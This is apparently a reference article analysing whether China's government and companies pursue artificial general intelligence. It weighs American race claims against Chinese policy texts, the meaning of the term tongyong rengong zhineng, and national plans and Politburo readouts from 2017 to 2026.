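# China's ambitions toward artificial general intelligence in the 2020s

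## The question, the actors and what would count as a national goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Several American companies say they aim to build it, but whether China shares that aim is disputed. American officials and executives often describe the United States and China as rivals in a race to AGI. Many analysts of Chinese policy think Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Both sides can quote Chinese sources accurately, because people in China have different goals and state them in texts that vary widely in authority.

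### The American race claims

The claim took its best-known official form in November 2024, in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The report's first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. The commissioners also wanted multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence procurement rating that would give the project national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story that ThePrint carried.

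In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence to support Helberg's sentence. He found a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all in the passages that recommend an American programme. The key findings of the relevant chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), are consistent with his account. They cover Chinese chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses of AI, but include no claim that Beijing has an AGI goal. Lovely did not conclude that China has no such goal, but asked why the commissioners would have left out solid evidence of one if they had it.

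Others have since gone further than Lovely. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race story "powerful, yet misleading". Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", though he added that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk of trying. A month earlier, in *Two Loops*, Ngor Luong (2026), a policy analyst on the USCC's own staff, had given an account quite different from Helberg's, describing a Chinese theory of AI leadership that rests on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model.

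The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, defends the opposing view, arguing that the strategy is "not about choosing between diffusion and AGI but about fusing them".

Much of the intensity of this debate comes from a belief about what AGI would do for whoever builds it first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. It holds that sufficiently advanced AI would take over AI research, so that even a small lead would compound until nobody could close it, and that the leader would then use that lead to build weapons and defences that neutralise every opponent cheaply. Someone who accepts both claims would see a Chinese AGI programme as an emergency, but a Chinese factory automation programme as ordinary economic competition.

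By September 2026, the same question mattered to the debate over whether American companies could safely slow down. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Zilan Qian replied in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American accounts of China's position mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative.

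### AGI, superintelligence, large models and diffusion

Definitions of AGI vary in how capable a system must be. The USCC defines it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Lovely pointed out that these are two different standards. A system that equalled an average person at everything would meet only the first.

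The higher bar is close to what most writers call superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Amadori and colleagues define AGI as AI that can automate most of the tasks people do, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain. The difference matters for understanding Chinese companies. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports an impression that these companies have become "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

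ChinaTalk reserves "AGI-pilled" for people who expect AI to surpass humans in essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years rather than decades, and who think this justifies large-scale investment. An official can believe that AGI is possible in principle but still see no reason to fund a crash programme.

"Large model" is the usual Chinese name for a large general AI model, such as those behind chatbots. Many are language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Diffusion is the spread and use of existing AI across the economy, as opposed to work on more capable systems. The two overlap in practice, since large models are a good part of what Chinese officials want to spread, and a subsidy for large models can serve either purpose. The Chinese phrase translated as "AGI", *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI".

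### Who "China" can mean

The Party leadership is at the top and consists of General Secretary Xi Jinping and the Politburo, a body of about two dozen people. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, turns the leadership's direction into national plans and opinions. The ministries below it have their own budgets and priorities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) funds projects, while the Cyberspace Administration decides when companies may release chatbots to the public. Baidu showed a first version of its chatbot in March 2023 and then, according to ChinaTalk, waited months for rules and a licence.

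Provinces and cities run their own programmes. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives, and *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a section on that inland city's initiatives. Local governments also formed some of the state-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which, according to Chan's newsletter High Capacity, play a key role in basic research, standards and training. The founders of private companies disagree about AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called it his company's destination, while Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from it. Individual researchers also have their own views, and a few have influence with the leadership. Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Lab, once briefed Xi on AI.

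Evidence about one of these actors is often poor evidence about another. The Jamestown Foundation article cites a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. It treats this statement and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the "Party-state" now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Wu's statement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, but it is little evidence of what the Politburo wants unless a Party document repeats it or the state funds that goal. Chan avoids the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make, of inferring DeepSeek's ambitions from ministers' priorities.

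### How a policy travels

Will Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) explains that the Politburo holds a half-day study session nearly every month on a topic Xi chooses. Outsiders learn about these and other Politburo meetings mostly through readouts, which are short official summaries. A single phrase in a readout can signal a change in policy. The State Council may then include the phrase in a national plan. Ministries issue notices and calls for projects, local governments publish measures that specify locations and amounts of money, and Party newspapers print articles explaining the phrase. These stages overlap and may come in a different order.

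ChinaTalk's debaters traced the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* through official policy. In spring 2023 a Politburo readout called for its development. A couple of months later an article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, cited the meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. MIIT made the term a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, very few by American standards. Local initiatives emphasised healthcare, government services, urban management and autonomous driving.

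The Skeptic in the debate takes this trail as proof that the leaders never meant AGI in the American sense. But a ministry writes down what it can fund and deliver, so a modest project list is better evidence of how the bureaucracy understood its instructions than of what the Politburo had in mind.

A five-year plan binds officials more than a newspaper essay does because superiors turn it into targets and hold people to them. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), local governments raced to build data centres to hit regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without regard for the local power grid or actual demand. The new plan calls for "orderly construction", which gives central planners back some control over where computing capacity goes.

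An essay sets no target and provides no budget, and no official has failed if nothing comes of it, but it can still indicate what the Party will allow in print. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, and jacquesthibs noted that some may take this as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. Nobody doubts that a State Council plan is policy. Leaders' speeches and ministry notices fall in between. A leader's speech carries great authority but usually no funding, and a ministry's notice commits only that ministry's funds.

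### Stated and revealed ambition

An actor's stated ambition is what it says it wants, in plans, speeches, interviews or filings. Its revealed ambition is what its spending, hiring, building and rule-making suggest it wants.

Statements mislead partly because slogans are easy to adopt. A city that copies the leadership's newest phrase into its industrial plan may want central funds, and a founder who promises AGI may be trying to attract investors and recruits. Denials can mislead too. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition" in AI; ChinaTalk's Skeptic counts this as evidence against a race, while the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to calm Washington. States also keep some goals secret, as China did when it built its first atomic bomb, tested in 1964, under the code name Project 596.

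Actions are harder to fake than statements, but they are often harder to interpret. In early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 AI chips like those in the United States. The Believer blames a chip shortage caused by American export controls and says China would build such clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small sites that were often underused. He infers that China lacked belief in AGI rather than chips. His argument is better than a comparison of totals because it considers how Chinese actors used the chips they had. But the DigiChina account offers another explanation for the scattered sites, local officials' pursuit of their performance indicators. The pattern does show that no central authority was gathering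 chips for an AGI project at the time, but it does not show what companies would have done with a larger supply.

Large spending can make China look more committed to AGI than it is. China put $47 billion into the third round of its state semiconductor fund, but phones, cars and the military need chips as well as advanced AI. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China emphasizes open models and rapid deployment by preference or because of constraints. Chan thinks both are true, which seems the safer assumption until the constraints ease and the companies and ministries have to choose.

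### Four steps of commitment

"Having a goal" can mean anything from using a word to running a crash programme, so the scale below grades an actor's commitment. The scale is original to this reference, Chinese officials do not use it, and it applies to one actor at a time. The right-hand column applies it to China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, a goal that predates the boom in large models, with facts from Chan, ChinaTalk and the USCC.

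| Step | What the actor has done | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Used the term in its own text or speech | Planners single out the chip industry in 2014 |
| Endorsed | Said that the thing is worth pursuing | Xi tells scientists in 2021 to "resolutely win the battle over key core technologies" |
| Tasked | Given a body the job and the money | A state chip fund starts in 2014; its third round holds $47 billion |
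| Targeted | Set an outcome with a date | Global leadership in all major segments by 2030 |

The dates show that a state can take the steps out of order. Targets also make progress measurable. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of 40 percent of the domestic market for Chinese mobile-phone chips, along with market-share targets for robots, batteries and other goods. This allowed the South China Morning Post to claim in April 2024 that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of the plan's targets. Nobody can measure progress in this way toward a goal that leaders have only praised. Chan, who denies that policymakers are pursuing AGI, describes the semiconductor effort as "Manhattan Project-like". The USCC used the same comparison for the AGI programme it wanted from Congress.

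AGI counts as a national goal only if the Party leadership or the State Council reaches at least the third step on the scale, by giving some body the job of building AGI and the means to try. A target with a date would settle the question. A founder's promise or a city's action plan would not be enough. The scale measures only public commitments, so a secret programme would score low. Scores also depend on translation, because a ministry that funds *tongyong rengong zhineng* has tasked someone with AGI only if the phrase means AGI.

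## What the Chinese term for general AI means

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) consists of three two-character words. *Rengong* (人工) means "artificial" and *zhineng* (智能) means "intelligence", and together they are the ordinary Chinese term for AI. *Tongyong* (通用) combines *tong*, to pass through or connect, with *yong*, to use. It describes things that work everywhere or serve many purposes, and it is also the standard equivalent of the English "general", as in *Tongyong Qiche*, the Chinese name for General Motors. It can also be translated as "common", "universal" or "general-purpose".

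The English and Chinese terms differ in what "general" describes. In English, it comes directly before "intelligence", and "general intelligence" is an old idea in psychology, a single underlying factor proposed to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. "Artificial general intelligence" therefore suggests an artificial version of something people already have. In Chinese, *tongyong* ("general") comes before the whole expression for AI, so the simplest reading is "AI that is general", which does not specify a level of ability. Its usual opposite, *zhuanyong rengong zhineng* (专用人工智能, specialised AI), differs by a single character, and the pair sounds much like "general-purpose" and "special-purpose".

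Chinese readers face the same ambiguity. In the essay *论通用人工智能之"通"*, the philosopher Yan Hongxiu considers two things the character *tong* in the phrase might convey: a contrast with AI confined to particular fields, and a likeness to human intelligence. Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general AI"), finds that technical writers don't define the term consistently or agree on how to measure progress towards general AI.

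### One concept or two

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at CSET, gave the history of the phrase in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. His colleague Pei Wang proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI". He, at least, saw no difference in meaning between the two orders, which weakens any argument based on grammar alone.

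Hannas and Chang rely mainly on usage. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. *从基础智能到通用智能* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generative AI in a Chinese automation journal, does this in its abstract. Hannas and Chang conclude that the question is settled and that both countries are "talking the same endgame".

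Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) had earlier read the evidence differently. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, they examined hundreds of Chinese documents and took the phrase to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it. They liked the Chinese word order because it did not tie the goal to a comparison with people, and hoped that a rarer variant copying the English order, *rengong tongyong zhineng* (人工通用智能), would not catch on. By January 2025, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, were defining "general artificial intelligence" as a state in which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. ChatGPT came out between the two reports, and Chinese usage may have changed with it.

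The brackets show which English term a Chinese author has in mind, but not how capable the author thinks AGI must be. English-speaking authors disagree about that too. The shared word is even weaker evidence of a shared "endgame", because a government can use the same word as an American laboratory and want AGI much less, or later, or for other reasons.

On the opposing side, ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the Politburo first used the phrase a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the leaders may have been thinking mostly of language models. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) argues that the few Chinese policy documents containing the phrase seem to mean something closer to "general-purpose AI" than to AGI as Americans understand it.

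Other Chinese writing from the period supports them. *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at a science-information institute in Guangdong, used the phrase for ChatGPT and the technology developing around it, and advised the province on how to develop it. Introducing *通用AI元年已过,落地应用如何破局?*, a set of short commentaries by Li, Li and Zhang, the editors of the Global Times website called 2023 "year one" of *tongyong rengong zhineng* because large models had arrived. Few people would say that AI matching humans at most tasks arrived in 2023, so these editors must have used the phrase for something less advanced.

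Chan translates the same Chinese term as "General-Purpose AI" in the title of a Beijing city document and as "AGI" in the name of a new research center at the University of Science and Technology of China. Varying the translation seems right, since the term can easily mean different things in a research center's name and a city's industrial policy. This difference also makes his disagreement with Hannas and Chang smaller than it first appears. Their team's studies draw heavily on scientific papers and research institutes, while he describes what governments publish, so both sides could be right about the texts they know best.

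### The People's Daily explanation of 2023

A People's Daily article explaining the Politburo's phrase is the best single piece of evidence of what the term means. Its title, 重视通用人工智能发展, means roughly "Attach importance to the development of general AI". According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the article was about systems that can do multiple tasks, and its author said the technology was in its "early stages".

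Much of the passage Chan quotes from it fits this summary. The author writes that specialised AI uses a particular set of algorithms for particular tasks, while general AI can combine text, images and speech and draw on past experience when given a new task. A reader in 2023 could have taken this for an optimistic description of the next chatbot. The passage doesn't mention machines that improve themselves, replace most workers or decide the balance of power between states.

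But the Skeptic leaves out one sentence, which Chan quotes in full without giving it much weight. In it, the People's Daily author writes that general AI is "also called strong AI" (又称强人工智能). English reference works, such as EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, also give "strong AI" as another name for AGI. If the author meant "strong AI" in this sense, the article supports Hannas and Chang.

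The rest of the sentence describes what strong AI can do. In Chan's translation, general AI can "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way". The Chinese is more vivid, following the words "like a person" (像人一样) with two set phrases that Chinese teachers might use to praise a pupil. *Ju yi fan san* (举一反三) means to be shown one thing and work out three more, and *chu lei pang tong* (触类旁通) means to understand one case and so grasp similar ones. The second phrase contains the *tong* of *tongyong*.

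The author compares AI with people only in how it learns. A system could carry a lesson from one task to another as people do and still be worse than most people at most jobs. The passage sets no threshold, such as matching an average adult or an expert, and specifies no range of tasks. It therefore falls short of the usual definition of AGI, though it requires more than software with many functions. The closest English definition is one that Hannas and colleagues gave in 2022 and later dropped, which described broadly capable AI without fixing a level of ability.

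The remark about "early stages" is ambiguous. The Skeptic takes it to mean that nobody in the leadership expects AGI soon. It could also mean that general AI already exists in an immature form, which would fit large models, or that work towards a distant goal has only just begun. Gao Wen, the laboratory head who once briefed Xi, used the same vocabulary in the People's Daily in February 2025 when he described a transition from weak AI to strong AI, which on his account had not yet arrived. If "strong AI" and *tongyong rengong zhineng* are still two names for one thing, then the phrase had come to mean something beyond the models of the day, but Gao may not have meant the same thing as the 2023 author.

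### The term in use

The State Council's 2017 plan, China's first national strategy for AI, uses the term once, by Chan's count, in a call for research on "data-driven" *tongyong rengong zhineng* "mathematical models and theories" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). Chan translates the term here as "AGI", and the Jamestown Foundation translates it as "general artificial intelligence". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which predates the dispute by years, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". (The second "data" is evidently a slip for "mathematical", as the two Chinese words begin with the same character.) The wording "common AI" gives English readers no hint that the passage might concern AGI.

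Context does little to settle the meaning. The phrase comes last in a list of topics under big data intelligence, after reasoning, creative AI and decisions made with incomplete information. A mathematical theory of AI that generalises would suit either reading. The drafters used other words to compare machines with people, calling for sensing beyond human ability and for human-machine combinations whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". They did not attach either aim to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which counts a little against the AGI reading.

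Analysts have nonetheless relied heavily on the phrase. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* traces China's announced intent to create broadly capable AI, "also called" AGI, to the 2017 plan, while translating the Chinese term as "General Purpose AI". The Jamestown Foundation quotes the phrase as proof that general intelligence was a core research target from the start, but later in the same article says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name.

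Local subsidies are often easier to interpret. At the end of 2023, the Anhui provincial government and a national computing society held a competition in the city of Wuhu for innovative applications of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. More than 300 teams took part, and some winners could receive provincial subsidies if they set up locally. The organisers must have meant large models or something similar, because AGI does not exist and so has no applications. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless presents the contest as part of China's turn towards AGI.

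Beijing's May 2023 measures to support the field are less clear. Chan finds that they hardly differ from a general AI policy, offering the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications. His reasoning amounts to a substitution test: if "AI" could replace the longer phrase throughout without changing anything, the phrase does not mean AGI. Most of the document, as the Jamestown Foundation describes it, fails this test. One clause, however, calls for exploring new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能新路径) through brain-inspired systems and embodied ones, meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot's. Here the term seems to mean something beyond what the city's companies already sell, since that would not require a new path. The drafters seem to have used one term both for the large models they were subsidising and for whatever might come after them.

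Nearly the same wording appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which encourages work on multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence and then calls for exploring "development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took this as a commitment to AGI. A reader objected that "general-purpose" AI was the better translation, and the poster replied that this "certainly changes things". The reader then conceded that the phrase is "genuinely ambiguous" and could refer to something like AGI. That seems fair, since "exploring" suggests something not yet achieved and the sentence lists the goal separately from today's main lines of research, but the plan does not specify how capable the result should be.

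Alibaba's Wu Yongming, also known as Eddie Wu, was much less ambiguous in a speech in autumn 2025. He used the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence and defined them as "an intelligent system with human-level general cognitive abilities" (具备人类通用认知能力的智能系统). Here *tongyong* describes human cognitive abilities, which is the sense of "general" in the English term. Wu then separated AGI from superintelligence, which he said would surpass people and improve itself. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also used the English letters when he named his company's goal.

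However, Wu has used more than one threshold. Earlier in 2025, ChinaTalk reports, he described AGI as able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities and linked it to the half of world output that goes to wages. A system could meet that definition without meeting his later one.

### A rule for reading the term

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* should be read as AGI only when the speaker or text sets the standard at human ability across most cognitive tasks, as Wu did. An English abbreviation in brackets makes that reading more likely, but it is not enough unless the text also indicates the level of ability meant. If the text treats the technology as something people can already apply, buy or enter in a competition, "general-purpose AI" is the right translation, and the term usually refers to large models.

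Many official texts give neither clue, so this report leaves the phrase in Chinese in those cases. For central documents from 2023 onwards, the People's Daily article offers a reasonable default meaning, which is AI that applies what it has learned from one task to another, as a person would. That definition specifies no level of ability, and Wu's cannot supply one because he speaks only for Alibaba. When a ministry funds *tongyong rengong zhineng* without defining it, only the project documents can show whether the money is for work on AGI.

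## National plans and leaders' statements from 2017 to 2026

Analysts who see official Chinese interest in AGI disagree by almost nine years about when it began. The Jamestown Foundation starts with the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, starts with a Politburo meeting in April 2023. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, places the first explicit reference in a major national document in March 2026. All three rely at least partly on the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), so the disagreement is largely about how much commitment its use implies.

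### The 2017 plan

Under the State Council's 2017 plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced AI in the world by 2020. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead in some technologies, and by 2030 it was to lead overall and become the world's main centre of AI innovation. The core AI industry was to reach at least 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

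The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* does not appear in any of these goals. It appears only once in the State Council's Chinese text, in a box of research topics. The goals for 2025 include breakthroughs in AI with "autonomous learning ability", in DigiChina's translation, and those for 2030 include breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Researchers might well work in those fields in order to build AGI, but they might also do so for narrower purposes, such as improving driverless cars.

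The plan reaches only "named" on the four-step scale. The State Council made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for a major national project on AI theory and core technologies. The project's subjects included big data intelligence, the heading under which the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears. A mathematician could presumably have won a grant to work on theories of it, which is an argument for a higher score. But the ministry was responsible for AI research as a whole, and could have done that job well without funding this topic.

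The Jamestown Foundation also relies on a passage in which the drafters asked for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", and concludes that "generalizable intelligence" was a core research target from 2017. In machine learning, though, a model generalises if it works on examples that it did not see in training. Even a system that only reads X-rays must do this to be useful. The drafters put the aim under machine-learning theory, next to explainability, where the ordinary technical meaning fits well.

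The plan's goal for 2030 is a better argument for 2017 than either of these quotations. It requires China to lead the world in AI, whatever the state of the art is by then. If an American company built AGI in 2029, Chinese officials could hardly claim the lead a year later without something similar. In that sense, the plan has committed China since 2017 to matching AGI if somebody else builds it. But China could also meet the goal if nobody has AGI by 2030.

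### Xi's study session of October 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, where Gao Wen lectured. Xi urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontiers of AI and to seek "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems. The readout, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in full, does not contain the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

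The Jamestown Foundation said Xi was carrying out the 2017 plan's "AGI objectives" without using the term, but the plan had no such objectives. Xi's words about breakthroughs come almost verbatim from the plan's statement of basic principles, which covers all kinds of Chinese AI research (在理论、方法、工具、系统等方面取得变革性、颠覆性突破). He was repeating the plan's general ambition, and nothing in the readout connects it with the one item in the box.

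The session therefore doesn't reach any step of the scale, but it is evidence against the view that Chinese leaders have only ever cared about applications. Xi asked for China to be "in the front ranks" of theoretical research before speaking at length about uses of AI in schools, hospitals, transport, elder care and domestic service. A government interested only in adoption would have little reason to send scientists into unexplored areas of research.

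### The Politburo meeting of April 2023

The phrase 通用人工智能 first appeared in a Politburo readout on 28 April 2023, after the body's quarterly meeting on the economy. It took up part of one sentence: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. In Heide's translation, "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and officials should also build an innovation ecosystem and take risk prevention seriously. South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* uses "pay attention to" and "AGI" instead.

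The verb, *zhongshi* (重视), means to regard something as important. Leaders who use it are saying that something is worth pursuing, which is the second step of the scale, "endorsed", but they aren't telling anybody what to do about it. The Politburo used the same verb for preventing risks, so the sentence doesn't put development ahead of caution.

ChatGPT had come out five months earlier. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had launched similar services, and that the internet regulator had that same month drafted rules requiring a security assessment before such products reached the public. An instruction to promote the technology and watch its risks would have made sense as a response to these chatbots. But the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains economic policy, quoted the Politburo and then defined the term as AI with "universality,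 autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity go well beyond what most people wanted from a chatbot in 2023. Like the People's Daily explanation, this definition does not use human ability as a benchmark.

Heide reads the meeting and the documents the city of Beijing issued soon afterwards as a "clear policy shift" towards the technological paradigms of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He is right about the paradigm, since the city's documents concentrate on large models and the shortage of chips for training them. But adopting these companies' methods doesn't necessarily mean sharing their goal of AGI. Officials who wanted large models for customer service and factory planning would have needed the same chips, and would have had no particular reason to care whether the models led to AGI.

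The industry ministry's later funding round is the only central action among the candidates that offers money. It formally reaches the third step, "tasked", because the ministry set a job and offered funds for it. But the round called for clusters of 1,024 graphics processors, and the job looks like building the infrastructure for large models. The ministry also listed the term beside the metaverse, which suggests that officials saw it as one promising industry among several, since hardly anyone would rank the metaverse with a technology they expected to decide the balance of power. A ministry's funding round does not meet the test for a national goal, which requires the Party leadership or the State Council to assign the task.

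### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo did not study AI again until 25 April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention to Chinese AI. In CSET's translation of the readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke of the need to "win superiority in the field of AI" and invoked the whole-nation system. He singled out high-end chips and basic software for concentrated effort, and the state news agency used the phrase "strongly oriented toward applications" in its headline. The readout does not mention *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which the Politburo had endorsed two years earlier, though the session was a good occasion to announce an AGI goal if the leadership had been moving steadily towards one.

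Helen Toner, a director at CSET, was struck by how little the message had changed. In a DigiChina forum, she pointed out that the readout contains nothing about generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She saw the choice of lecturer as further evidence. Zheng Nanning is a machine-learning researcher of an older school who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and a Politburo preoccupied with AGI would probably have invited somebody else.

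Toner's list also shows that the omission of AGI is weak evidence on its own, since the readout also omits generative AI, which Chinese officials were actively regulating and promoting in 2025. She called the readout "only one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking and acknowledged that the leaders might be avoiding the newer topics only in front of an outside audience.

Other contributors to the forum drew more from the session. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it confirmed that China expects to compete through adoption. In her view, this explained why, after ChatGPT, the government had worked on market reforms and access to data and computing power instead of putting its main resources behind "handpicked AGI champions". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute described a more worried leadership that increasingly believed the United States was racing to AGI for a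 decisive advantage over China, and he summarized Xi's position as "game on for AI supremacy".

These readings conflict less than they appear to. Triolo's evidence concerns what Chinese leaders fear, and he says they are responding by making chips and software that Washington cannot cut off. Leaders could pursue this defensive programme just as energetically whether or not they believed in AGI. Loke's point about money is more direct evidence of whether the government wants AGI soon, because a government that did would have a strong reason to choose a few champions and fund them.

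Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, took a position between them. She thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI if it was useful to the economy and reasonably safe. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and finds a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". Costigan's reading is plausible, since it requires only that officials have no objection. Jamestown's is harder to accept, because the Politburo had already endorsed the phrase openly and could have done so again.

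Xi was more forthcoming about danger at the session. He said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, noted that Xi had not named any particular risk, but thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that dangers from the most advanced systems were on the agenda. If so, the leaders may have privately discussed something like AGI as a hazard, but that would not mean they had made it a goal.

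### AI Plus

Four months later the State Council issued AI Plus, which the Jamestown Foundation treats as the point where AGI became part of long-term national planning. The programme sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and promises a "revolutionary leap in productive forces".

Gong Ke, who directs a national institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, gave a very different account on a World Economic Forum panel in January 2026. He told the audience that anyone who reads the "AI+" policy document "cannot find any words talking about AGI", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He described the document's goals as rates of use, which for AI agents and smart devices are to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

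Gong had some reason to reassure a foreign audience, but anyone can check his claim about the wording. None of the passages Jamestown quotes from the programme contains the phrase. They concern scientific large models, AI agents, companies built around AI, and the sale of models and agents as services. The article calls some of these capabilities "AGI-adjacent" and concludes that the State Council had made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. That conclusion goes too far, because a government that wants 70 percent adoption within two years must have in mind products that already exist or nearly do.

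Jamestown similarly concludes that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy, citing a June 2025 meeting where industry ministry officials decided to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). But a general large model in this pairing is one that many industries can use, as opposed to one made for steelworks or banks, and the models behind all popular chatbots fit that description.

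The 2026 five-year plan uses both terms in consecutive sentences. It calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and then for developing general large models and industry-specific ones together. If the two terms meant the same thing, the plan would be telling officials to look for a path to a technology and also to develop it. The more natural reading is that general large models are the current technology and *tongyong rengong zhineng* is something that may come later. This weakens Jamestown's 2025 reading and supports the view that the 2026 plan refers to AGI.

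AI Plus omits AGI, but Gong said the government understood AGI's importance and had chosen to put more emphasis on diffusion. His account as an insider is some evidence that officials take AGI seriously. It is not a commitment, though, and AI Plus itself doesn't reach even the first step of the scale.

### What "explore" means in the 2026 plan

The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* appeared again in March 2026, in chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). The plan includes one short clause about it: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*". It gives no date, measure of success or responsible body.

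The easiest way to judge how much "explore" (*tansuo*, 探索) commits anyone to is to compare it with the plan's other verbs. The plan orders "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) and "decisive breakthroughs" (决定性突破) in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields. It directs researchers to develop (研制) high-performance AI chips and a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Elsewhere it sets numerical targets, such as 500,000 advanced 5G base stations and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power.

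The items that officials are to "explore" are much more modest. They include spring and autumn school holidays, rules on who owns what an AI system produces, and offshore data centres. Research agencies are to explore paying prizes for results instead of subsidies. In these cases, "explore" means that people may try something, and a failed trial does not breach the plan.

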